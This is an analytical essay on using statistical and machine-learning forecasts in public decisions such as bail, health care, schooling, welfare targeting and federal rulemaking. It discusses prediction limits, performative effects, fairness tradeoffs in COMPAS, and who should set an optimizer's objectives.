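R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which means their typical error was about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. They scored about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, where the typical error was about 2.5% smaller.

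A simple model with four variables predicted almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the same outcome or a similar one. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to miss unusual cases, such as evicted families, which are the ones an agency would most want to find.

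By then researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile that with the scores. Social scientists may understand less than they thought, or they may understand what eviction does to families on average without being able to predict which family will be evicted next. The second explanation seems right, but it doesn't help an agency that has to choose individual families.

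### More outcomes, more people and newer models

Poor prediction does not seem limited to the six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

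Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the elaborate models were only slightly more accurate than simple ones. For the median outcome, they scored 0.01 higher than a model with a single variable, and even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes the gain was only 0.06. Height looked like an exception at first, but a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted it nearly as well as the best model.

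These forecasts were made six years ahead, using data on about 2,100 families. Many agencies forecast only weeks or months ahead and have far more records, so their forecasts may be more accurate. Cantrell and colleagues also left out some of the newest methods.

The Netherlands offers a test with far more people. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One group of entries used a survey. The other used government registers covering jobs, income, housing and family ties for the whole population. The contest scored entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds (recall, R) with the share of its positive predictions that come true (precision, P):

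F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | about 6 million | 1,382 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The survey's score in the table is inflated because births were more common among the people surveyed. After adjustment it was still 0.63, and when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the register model made larger errors. The survey's great advantage was that it asked people whether and when they meant to have a child. A model using only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries failed to beat it. The register model, which had six million detailed files, predicted about as well as that one question.

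Newer kinds of model have helped more in some places than in others. In the Dutch contest, a language model retrained on life histories scored 0.57, just behind an older method, though the contest took place in 2024 and language models have improved a lot since. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) turned the records of 6.9 million Swedes into short biographies and predicted who would move to another municipality. On a measure of how well a model ranks likely movers, a small language model scored 0.47 and a simple regression scored 0.41, while a random ranking would have scored 0.14.

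*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for the newer models, using a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. The model correctly predicted the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage or a new job, 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. The model therefore improved predictions of timing much more than predictions of the event itself. Some of these events are also easy to guess. For someone who starts military service, for example, the next event is nearly always finishing it.

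In November 2026 Ye, Huo and colleagues introduced a specialised model, Chiron, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. It predicted individuals' answers and choices correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. That is a real gain, but most of the items were questions on personality and attitudes, where someone's other answers to a questionnaire help a lot in predicting the next one. Those answers may be much less useful for predicting whether the person will lose a job in five years.

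### Poor methods, missing facts and chance

A forecast can fail because the method is poor, because the records lack relevant information, or because the outcome was not yet determined when the forecast was made. The Dutch contest provides some evidence on each of these causes.

The choice of method doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Very different methods scored similarly, combining them brought no improvement, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. More cases of the same kind wouldn't have helped much either, because scores barely improved beyond about 100,000 people.

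Missing information clearly made the predictions worse. Removing people's stated intentions from the survey lowered performance substantially. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people covered by both sources, so each source contained information the other lacked.

To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and luck. Of two couples alike in every recorded way, one may conceive in the first month of trying and the other in the thirtieth, and some pregnancies fail. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in the simulated survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. That is well above 0.76, the best score anyone achieved. But the simulation left out other kinds of luck,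 such as meeting a partner or losing a job, so the highest achievable score is probably lower in reality.

Better models may make forecasts about people somewhat more accurate, particularly if they can use records that older methods couldn't process. They can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, and collecting more facts creates other problems. For example, an agency could predict births better by asking every resident about their plans, but many residents would reasonably object.

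### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about people, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcomes they predict, because they lead to decisions that affect those people. Wang and colleagues point out that setting higher bail for someone predicted to reoffend can make reoffending more likely, and that a higher interest rate can make a borrower less likely to repay. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in a 2020 paper.

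Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate. The lender adds a surcharge that rises with predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk ends up adding half a point to the real default rate. If the forecast is f, the default rate d is

d = 10% + 0.5f

A model trained on the old records forecasts a 10% default rate. The lender adds the matching surcharge, and 15% of the borrowers default. The model is retrained on the new records and forecasts 15%, so the lender raises the surcharge, and 17.5% default. After more rounds the forecast settles at 20%, which matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It would pass any ordinary test of accuracy, although the surcharge caused half the defaults.

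A forecast of zero has a smaller error than the forecast of 20%, even though it is wrong about the risk. As with the parole groups in Burgess's table, the average squared error is (f − d)² + d(1 − d), where f is the forecast and d is the default rate. When the forecast is 20%, 20% default and the error is 0.16. A forecast of zero leads to no surcharge, so only 10% default and the error is 0.10.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a college advises every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 40%, and some students have a 50% chance of dropping out without advising and a 30% chance with it. In the first year, the model predicts 50% for these students, the college advises them, and 30% drop out. Retrained on that year alone, the model predicts 30% for similar students the next year, so the college doesn't advise them and 50% drop out. If the college keeps retraining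 the model on only the latest year, the forecast will alternate between 20 points too high and 20 points too low.

Wang and colleagues describe a version of this problem in hospitals, where a model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Their risk was lower because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

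### Rules that go stale

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and institutions often use a score far from where its developers built it. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score that did worse than unaided judges in a recent study, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. But Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases.

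A risk score can greatly overstate a person's risk when it is used in a place with less violent crime. Suppose 10% of defendants in the original data committed a violent crime, and the rate was 30% among those the score labelled high-risk. If the score is used in a county where the overall rate is 1%, and the warning signs distinguish people just as well there, the risk for someone with the same label is a little under 4%. A judge who detains people because the score puts their risk at 30% would be detaining many who pose a small fraction of that risk.

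Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that reflect old risks after conditions have changed. If a court starts texting defendants about their hearings, for instance, a score trained on earlier records will overstate how many fail to appear. Retraining on newer records helps, but by the time a lender's records show who defaulted, the economy may have changed again. Upstart, whose software assesses borrowers, warns that its models may not accurately predict loan performance in bad economic conditions.

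### Three systems in use

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a tool in 2017 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. An outside study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. If 70 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would catch 23 of them, miss 47 and raise 157 false alarms. Epic later stopped selling this version, which was the same for every hospital.

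Wisconsin launched a system in 2012 that gives schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it using nearly ten years of data. The scores ranked pupils by risk accurately, but the system had at most a small effect on graduation, and possibly none.

The third case went better. In a six-year randomised trial of MAAPS, a data-driven advising programme for university students, the graduation rate at Georgia State University rose by 7 percentage points.

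The three studies measured different things, so their results can't show which system was best. The sepsis study measured detection, not whether patients survived. The Wisconsin study measured graduation but had no random assignment. The Georgia State trial used random assignment but tested the whole advising programme, so it can't show how much of the 7 points came from the forecasts. A college that bought the software but hired no advisers shouldn't expect the same result.

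Still, unlike the sepsis tool, Wisconsin's scores worked as forecasts, but there was no evidence that giving them to schools led to anything useful. Georgia State had advisers whose job was to act on its forecasts. This is the most likely reason the two education programmes had different results, although universities also differ from schools in many other ways.

According to Liu and colleagues, some other sepsis warning systems have led to more treatment and worked at a second location. Deaths fell after hospitals introduced another, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Organisations often introduce tools alongside wider reforms, which makes the tools' own effect hard to isolate. Tools also can't help if staff don't use them. In an earlier pilot, an employment service gave randomly chosen caseworkers software that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker,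 but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

### The seven critiques

Wang and colleagues think that such failures come from predictive optimization itself and that better engineering won't remove them. They imagine a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test and has a low enough predicted accident risk can get a licence. Officials expect 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers.

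Families then start moving to wealthier neighbourhoods, because an address there improves the score. The model works less well than promised, because its data included no drivers under 16 and contained speeding violations instead of accidents. Teenagers who pass decide they must be safe drivers and take more risks, and those who fail can't find out why. Wang and colleagues draw seven general critiques from problems like these. The last column of the table shows whether each critique also applies to a person who makes the forecast.

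| Critique | Example | Does it count against human forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can increase reoffending | Yes |
| The system predicts a stand-in for what matters | Arrests in place of crimes | Partly: people can weigh several aims, but needn't say which |
| The data differ from the cases to be decided | Courts nationwide use a score built on a small sample from Ohio | Yes, but people may notice a change sooner |
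| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The Fragile Families results | Yes, at least as much |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | More false alarms for groups with higher arrest rates | Yes |
| People can't effectively contest the result | Defendants can't correct wrong records behind a COMPAS score | It depends on the institution |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after theirs | Yes, though tricks spread less easily |

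Wang and colleagues checked the seven critiques against eight systems, including COMPAS, a hiring platform and a life-insurance score, and found concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations. For many combinations, the evidence is only partial and comes from studies of similar systems or the researchers' own analysis, in part because developers disclose so little. The researchers also chose these eight systems because their consequences are serious, so the results don't show how common the flaws are among prediction systems in general.

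### Whether people escape the critiques

The critique about unequal errors rests largely on arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, sorts people into a high-risk group, 60% of whom reoffend, and a low-risk group, 20% of whom do. The labels are equally reliable in two towns with 100 defendants each, but 50 defendants reoffend in the first town and 30 in the second.

| | First town | Second town |
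|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk but didn't reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| All who didn't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Share of these wrongly labelled | 60% | 14% |

A harmless person in the first town is about four times as likely to get the wrong label as one in the second. A forecaster whose risk estimates are equally reliable in both towns cannot equalise these rates unless its predictions are perfect. A parole board faces the same problem as COMPAS, though nobody may have calculated its error rates.

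The limits on prediction apply to people too. Social workers were not asked to compete in the Fragile Families Challenge, but the record of experts against formulas gives little reason to think they would have won. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that a rule using two facts about a defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. This weakens the case for expensive software, but it is not evidence that judges predict better.

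People have some advantages over predictive models. A judge who hears that the court now sends text reminders can take that into account the same day, though the bail studies suggest that many judges would adjust for the wrong things. People are also harder to game on a large scale. Applicants learn what interviewers like to hear, but interviewers differ, while a trick that beats a widely used score works wherever that score is used. The COMPAS questionnaire includes statements for defendants to agree or disagree with, such as one about treating people roughly to send a message, and most defendants can guess which answer is safer.

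A human examiner in West Dakota who tried to predict each teenager's future accidents would face nearly all of the same problems. The old minimum age has very few of them. Nobody can change their age by moving house, families know years ahead when a child can drive, and a refusal needs no explanation. The rule is crude and keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road, but it doesn't depend on predicting what any of them will do. Most of the critiques therefore apply to forecasting individual behaviour, whoever does it. They are reasons to prefer general rules, help for everyone who qualifies, or partial lotteries, in which everyone above a minimum standard has the same chance. Wang and colleagues suggest such lotteries for college places and research grants.

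Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume predictive optimization illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer before anyone uses a system. Now, campaigners and journalists have to prove harm in one system after another, usually without access to the data. Moving the burden to developers makes sense because they have the data and promise accuracy, fairness and savings.

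The existing process may never have faced such a test. If only the new system is tested, a bad parole board can survive simply because it was there first. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave its faults in place or cause other serious harm. They also hold low-stakes uses, such as choosing whom to show travel advertisements, to a lower standard than decisions to detain someone. It would be fairer still to ask the same questions of whoever makes the forecasts now, and to include a simple rule in the comparison.

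### Helping more people or predicting better

An agency with money to spare can try to predict better who needs help, or it can offer help to more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when each does more good. They measure success by V, the share of the people in greatest need whom the agency reaches, and define the prediction-access ratio:

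PAR = (gain in V from screening more people) / (gain in V from better prediction)

Comparing wider screening with better prediction requires a stated size for each improvement, such as screening another 10% of the population and raising R² by 0.1. If the ratio of their benefits is 2, the extra screening reaches twice as many additional people in need as the better prediction does, so it is better value unless it costs more than twice as much.

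The paper's main example uses German records on 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and a modern machine learning model predicted how long spells would last with an R² of 0.15. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would be out of work for more than a year. If an employment agency interviewed the 100 with the highest predicted risk, it would find 42 of those 150. Interviewing 250 would find 84, and finding three-quarters would take about 400 interviews.

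With a model of this quality, screening another 10% of jobseekers generally found more of those in need than raising R² by 0.1. Raising R² that much might also be impossible. In the study of 484 life outcomes, thousands of models typically had an R² 0.01 higher than a prediction from a single variable.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Replacing random selection with a rough forecast helps a great deal. Further improvement helps again when forecasts are nearly perfect and the agency can screen about as many people as need help. Most public programmes are between these two points, where screening slightly more people usually helps more than an equally small improvement in prediction, especially if the agency can screen only a few of those in need. But if screening is expensive and a better model is cheap, the agency should buy the model.

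A rough forecast can be simple. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, identified only 1% to 8% fewer at-risk jobseekers than the full model. The agency could make up the difference by interviewing more people, and caseworkers could explain the tree to anyone who asked. In Wisconsin, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argued that the state could target help about as efficiently by choosing schools and districts as by scoring individual pupils.

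The German analysis assumes that it does no harm to screen someone who turns out not to need it. That's reasonable for an interview at a job centre, but wrongly investigating a family for child abuse harms them, and a nurse who gets too many false sepsis alerts may stop responding to the real ones. In those cases screening more people is no substitute for a better forecast. The analysis also counts everyone an agency finds, whether or not it manages to help them, so it supports wider access only if the agency has something useful to offer. Some resources, such as donor kidneys, also stay scarce whatever the budget.

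## Who decides what the system should aim for

A job centre that interviews more people at risk of long-term unemployment has already decided to aim at preventing it. It could instead have aimed to get people better-paid work, or to help those who would gain most from training. Better data can't show which of these aims is right. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes the same conflict among jobseekers that the college faced with Anna and Ben, between helping those who need it most and helping those who would benefit most.

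### One number for several aims

An optimiser ranks options by a single quantity, so anyone who cares about two things has to convert them to a common scale first. Suppose a city can afford one of two bus plans. Plan A carries 10,000 riders a day and reaches two of the city's five poorest districts. Plan B carries 8,000 and reaches all five. If the city counts each poor district it reaches as worth 500 extra riders, plan A wins by 11,000 to 10,500. If it counts each district as worth 1,000 riders, plan B wins by 13,000 to 12,000, even though the data on buses and passengers are the same.

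The city could also avoid the conversion by making one aim a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) compares a private bus company that maximises profit while providing a minimum level of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both consider access and money, but they may serve poor districts very differently. Access above the minimum does not itself count towards the company's aim, so its best plan tends to provide only the minimum.

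Somebody also has to choose which options the software compares. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a model for setting a regulatory fine may treat the decision as a single dollar amount, which leaves out the officials and hearings that produce real fines. Laufer and colleagues also warn against treating the word "optimal" as a justification for a decision. Almost any decision is optimal for some objective, and changing "maximise" to "minimise" in the same problem gives the opposite answer, which is equally optimal.

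Officials often can't say in advance how they would weigh their aims. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. An official may not know how many riders it is worth losing to serve another district, but still be sure, after seeing two bus maps, which plan is better. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), the computer scientist Narayanan thinks this is a serious problem for automated decisions, because the software must be given its goals in advance. He fears that the most persistent lobby will set those goals, or that programmers will pick whatever is easiest to build. In organ transplants, he writes, algorithms have put total benefit to patients ahead of other moral considerations, with little public debate.

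Lindblom's point doesn't rule out optimisation. A council could look at the bus maps that several weights produce and vote on one. That takes more work than asking for an objective at the start, and the council has to do it before the city buys the software.

### Where to set the bail threshold

A court that relies on risk scores has to decide how high a risk justifies jailing someone before trial. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 defendants. If released, 400 of them have a 5% chance of committing a crime, 300 have a 15% chance, 200 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. In this example, the forecasts are right on average and jailing defendants prevents these crimes.

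| Jail everyone whose risk is at least | People jailed | Jailed, but would have committed no crime | Released, and commit a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 125 |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 65 |
| 15% | 600 | 435 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from 60% to 30% prevents 60 more crimes and jails 140 more people who would have done nothing wrong. Lowering it again to 15% prevents another 45 crimes and jails another 255 such people. The forecasts are equally accurate in every row, so a court can't use accuracy to choose a row.

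Each threshold implies a price. Let H be the harm of jailing someone harmless and C the harm of a crime by someone the court released. Ignoring any harm to people who would have offended, jailing a defendant with risk p does more good than harm when pC is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

p > H / (H + C)

A court with a 30% threshold therefore treats one crime as about 2.3 times as bad as jailing one harmless person, and a court with a 15% threshold treats it as 5.7 times as bad. The judges may never have thought about either number. The New York bail study left this choice to judges and society.

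The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given amount of time in jail. As Narayanan reports, respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This is a good reason to suspect that many courts set the risk threshold too low. The survey would show a legislature how people weigh the harm of jail against the harm of crime, but it can't determine the right threshold by itself, because respondents were weighing harms to themselves, and a legislature may also care about who ends up in jail or how safe people feel.

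### When health spending stood in for illness

Even when everyone agrees on the aim, the software may optimize for something else. American health systems use prediction software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such tool, which affected millions of patients. The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for need.

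At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. They had less access to care, so less money was spent on treating them, and the software therefore rated them as less needy. Suppose two people have the same heart disease, but one sees a specialist every month, which costs $6,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and has costs of only $3,000. A perfect forecast of costs would rank the first patient well above the second.

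Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias more than halved the number of Black patients the tool selected for extra care. Correcting it would have raised the Black share of patients receiving that care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Comparing the forecasts with actual spending would not have exposed the bias, because the tool was built to predict spending. The researchers found it because they had access to the tool's objective, inputs and outputs, which outsiders rarely have.

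Since then, developers have become more willing to check their systems for unequal results than to check whether they predict the right thing. Narayanan wrote in 2025 that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix plainly discriminatory algorithms, though only under public or legal pressure. Facebook, for instance, changed how it targets advertisements. Sellers of hiring software now routinely commission bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict how well people do the job. A hiring tool could treat every group equally and still be useless. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

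### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated the COMPAS risk score and found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. *Techno-optimism and policy-pessimism in the public sector big data debate* (Vydra and Klievink, 2019) recounts that COMPAS didn't use race as an input and that its developer disputed the criticism on technical grounds. One defence was that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to about the same rate of reoffending in each group.

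Both sides could be right, because labels that are equally reliable for two groups generally produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as with the defendants in the two towns. In the table, 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, as do 30 of the 100 in group B. Score 1 repeats the towns' figures, and score 2 equalises the error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
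| **Score 1: equally reliable labels** | | |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Harmless people labelled high-risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| **Score 2: equal error rates** | | |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Harmless people labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

Score 2 wrongly labels harmless people high-risk at the same rate in both groups and misses one in five reoffenders in each. But a high-risk label now means a greater chance of reoffending for someone from group A than for someone from group B, so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to read the score correctly.

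A little algebra shows why this happens. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, m the share of those reoffenders whom the score misses, and v the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − m) reoffenders. For each of these it also flags (1 − v)/v harmless people. Dividing those false alarms by the (1 − p)N harmless people in the group gives the false alarm rate:

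f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

A risk score may be right about the same share of the people it flags in two groups, and miss the same share of dangerous people in each. If dangerous people are more common in one group, the score must then wrongly flag a different share of harmless people in each group, unless it never flags a harmless person. More data could reduce the errors, but as long as some remain, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

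The algebra treats p as a fixed input, but in practice p usually comes from arrest records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing, and a calibrated score will reproduce that part too.

### What a fairness measure can't settle

Narayanan thinks the argument over COMPAS started with the wrong question. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they hadn't committed, based on a score they could hardly understand or challenge. Many people would object to that however evenly the courts did it. A fairness measure compares defendants with one another but doesn't address what the state owes to any of them.

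Such a measure also cannot determine how much inequality is acceptable. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, based on cost and efficiency. An investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan considers this unjust because minimising cost perpetuated the effects of segregation. But someone still has to decide how much Amazon should spend to make up for a long history that it didn't create. According to Narayanan, researchers can devise a definition of fairness to support almost any answer, so the question should be settled through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections.

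This seems right about Amazon's deliveries but less so about courts. Discrimination law exists partly because majorities have been content to treat minorities badly, and a defendant's protection shouldn't depend on winning a public debate. Narayanan observes that redistributive policies are unpopular in the United States. He still accepts unequal error rates as a useful warning sign, and they give a judge or legislator a reason to investigate. But a judge or legislator can't determine from those rates how much crime or wrongful detention to accept in return for equalizing them.

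### Choosing means and choosing ends

The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger start their argument about where algorithms belong in politics with how machines learn. A credit-scoring system can improve because the bank finds out who repaid, which gives the system a right answer to learn from. Abortion law has no such answer, because citizens hold incompatible moral views and nobody is entitled to declare one of them correct. Even with a widely shared aim such as reducing crime, it is hard to know which policy caused an improvement, and voters may later change their minds about whether the policy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Major political decisions also tend to be new in some way, so there are few past cases to learn from.

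According to König and Wenzelburger, people in a democracy can learn what their goals should be, whereas an optimiser gets better at reaching the goal it already has. Citizens can argue, vote, regret the result and choose another goal, as many societies have done about the roles of men and women. A system trained in 1950 to match people with suitable jobs could have become extremely accurate at assigning women to typing pools, and its own measure of success would not have shown that anything was wrong. Free speech, equal votes and the chance to reverse earlier decisions make it possible for citizens to learn what to aim for, and König and Wenzelburger think it would be dangerous to let algorithms take over that learning.

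They are much more favourable to algorithms once voters and their representatives have set a goal, provided the goal is stable and similar situations recur. Some Danish municipalities forecast where elderly people will need help, and the American drug regulator has piloted software that searches side-effect reports for dangers that appeared only after a drug went on sale. Even then, politicians may not want accurate information. Before the Expo 2015 world fair in Milan, political actors interfered with a city data dashboard to make the city look better.

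Longo and Dobell (2018) draw a similar boundary in *The Limits of Policy Analytics*. They think continuous data analysis suits local problems that officials understand well. They think it can also extend to harder problems where people agree on objectives, but that such agreement is usually lacking. They recall that in 1973 *Business Week* promised economists a mathematical "supertool" for identifying which policy to use, and that a Canadian minister replied that he wasn't yet ready to replace his public servants with it.

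Means are hard to separate from ends because much goal-setting happens after the official goal has been set. A legislature that votes for "public safety" and leaves the bail threshold to a software vendor lets the vendor decide how many harmless people to jail for each crime prevented. The health systems wanted to help the sickest patients, but the choice of data column changed that aim. König and Wenzelburger concede that ambiguity returns when developers turn a policy goal into something a machine can measure. Their distinction is still useful, but elected bodies can't rely on it unless they examine the thresholds and proxies themselves.

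### What discretion and old categories hide

Officials who decide without software also have thresholds and priorities, usually unwritten ones. A bail judge who jails about a third of defendants is trading liberty against crime at some rate, but the public can't see that rate or vote on it. Thresholds can also differ among judges who use the same risk score, with unequal results. After Kentucky introduced a score, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan cites research that traced the gap to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

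Written rules can hide priorities too. Most American social programmes prioritise people by category, such as age or income. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, call this categorical prioritisation and argue that critics should compare algorithms with it. Georgetown University describes their two cases as the waiting lists that thousands of local governments use for housing vouchers and the formulas that distribute money to schools. They ask whether the basis for the priorities is explicit, how power affects them, and whether officials chose the rules by hand or derived them from a predictive model.

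Suppose a city puts families with children ahead of disabled adults on its housing list. Anyone can read that rule, but it doesn't show whether the city thinks the children need housing more, expects them to benefit more, or gave in to a better-organised lobby. The rule also treats a family in a cramped flat the same as one sleeping in a car, unless someone adds a category to distinguish them. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have given too little attention to the drawbacks of such categories and to the potential of predictive algorithms to reduce inequality.

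An explicit objective can make debate easier. Before voting, a council could run last year's housing applicants through the software under three different sets of weights and see who would have got a home each time. It can't run that test on a caseworker's sense of who deserves help. Statistical methods can also uncover the values implied by an existing policy. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) uses estimates of how PROGRESA, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families, affected different households, and works out whom the programme would have favoured under other priorities. A version that followed residents' stated preferences would have slightly reduced sickness among children. A version designed only to improve health would have given slightly more priority to Indigenous households.

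The best argument for prescriptive systems in government is that they can replace a secret preference with a published one, which gives citizens something definite to challenge. This answers much of the democratic objection, but only if people with the authority to choose the objective actually choose and publish it. Vydra and Klievink point out that deciding which data to include, leave out and combine is already political, and that complex algorithms can hide those decisions. Accuracy also doesn't always determine which model to choose. *A Baseline that Matters*, which compares algorithms with category-based rules, examines the whole range of models that perform almost equally well. When those models prioritize different people, choosing one is also a policy decision.

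Making everything explicit can also have drawbacks. Lindblom observed that people often agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Two councillors might both vote for bus plan B, one to help the poor and the other to please shopkeepers in the outer districts, and requiring them to agree on the value of a district could break the compromise. Discretion also lets officials act on values that the designers forgot. Judges often overrule risk scores because a defendant is young and therefore less to blame, and many risk scores don't account for this reduced blame. A court could add it to the objective, but only after somebody noticed the omission.

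### From single cases to the rules themselves

When an American federal agency makes a rule, the law generally requires it to publish a draft and consider public comments. Agencies can sometimes skip this process when they use software to handle individual cases. If a benefits agency's software sends every claim with a missing form to the back of the queue, it affects thousands of people much as a rule would, but nobody outside the agency gets a chance to comment. An article in Tech Policy Press calls this "invisible policymaking" and argues that some of these design choices should go through formal rulemaking.

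By 2026 agencies were also using AI to write the rules. In January, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, a large language model. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the text. According to meeting notes, Zerzan told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

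Some staff objected that writing rules requires experts who know the subject and the case law, and that mistakes could kill people. In a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text. The presenter thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could correct its errors. The department had by then lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

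Language models improved a great deal during 2026, so the worry about clumsy drafts may not last, but the question of what rules should aim for will remain. A rule on how often a company must inspect its pipelines reflects a tradeoff between the risk of explosions and the cost of inspections, much as a bail threshold reflects a tradeoff between crime and detention. A model asked to draft the rule will supply an interval, perhaps by following similar rules, even if no official has decided how much safety is worth paying for.

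*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. This target was explicit but crude. The number of rules is a poor proxy for the burden they impose, since one rule may cost an industry billions while another corrects a form, and it does not measure their benefits at all.

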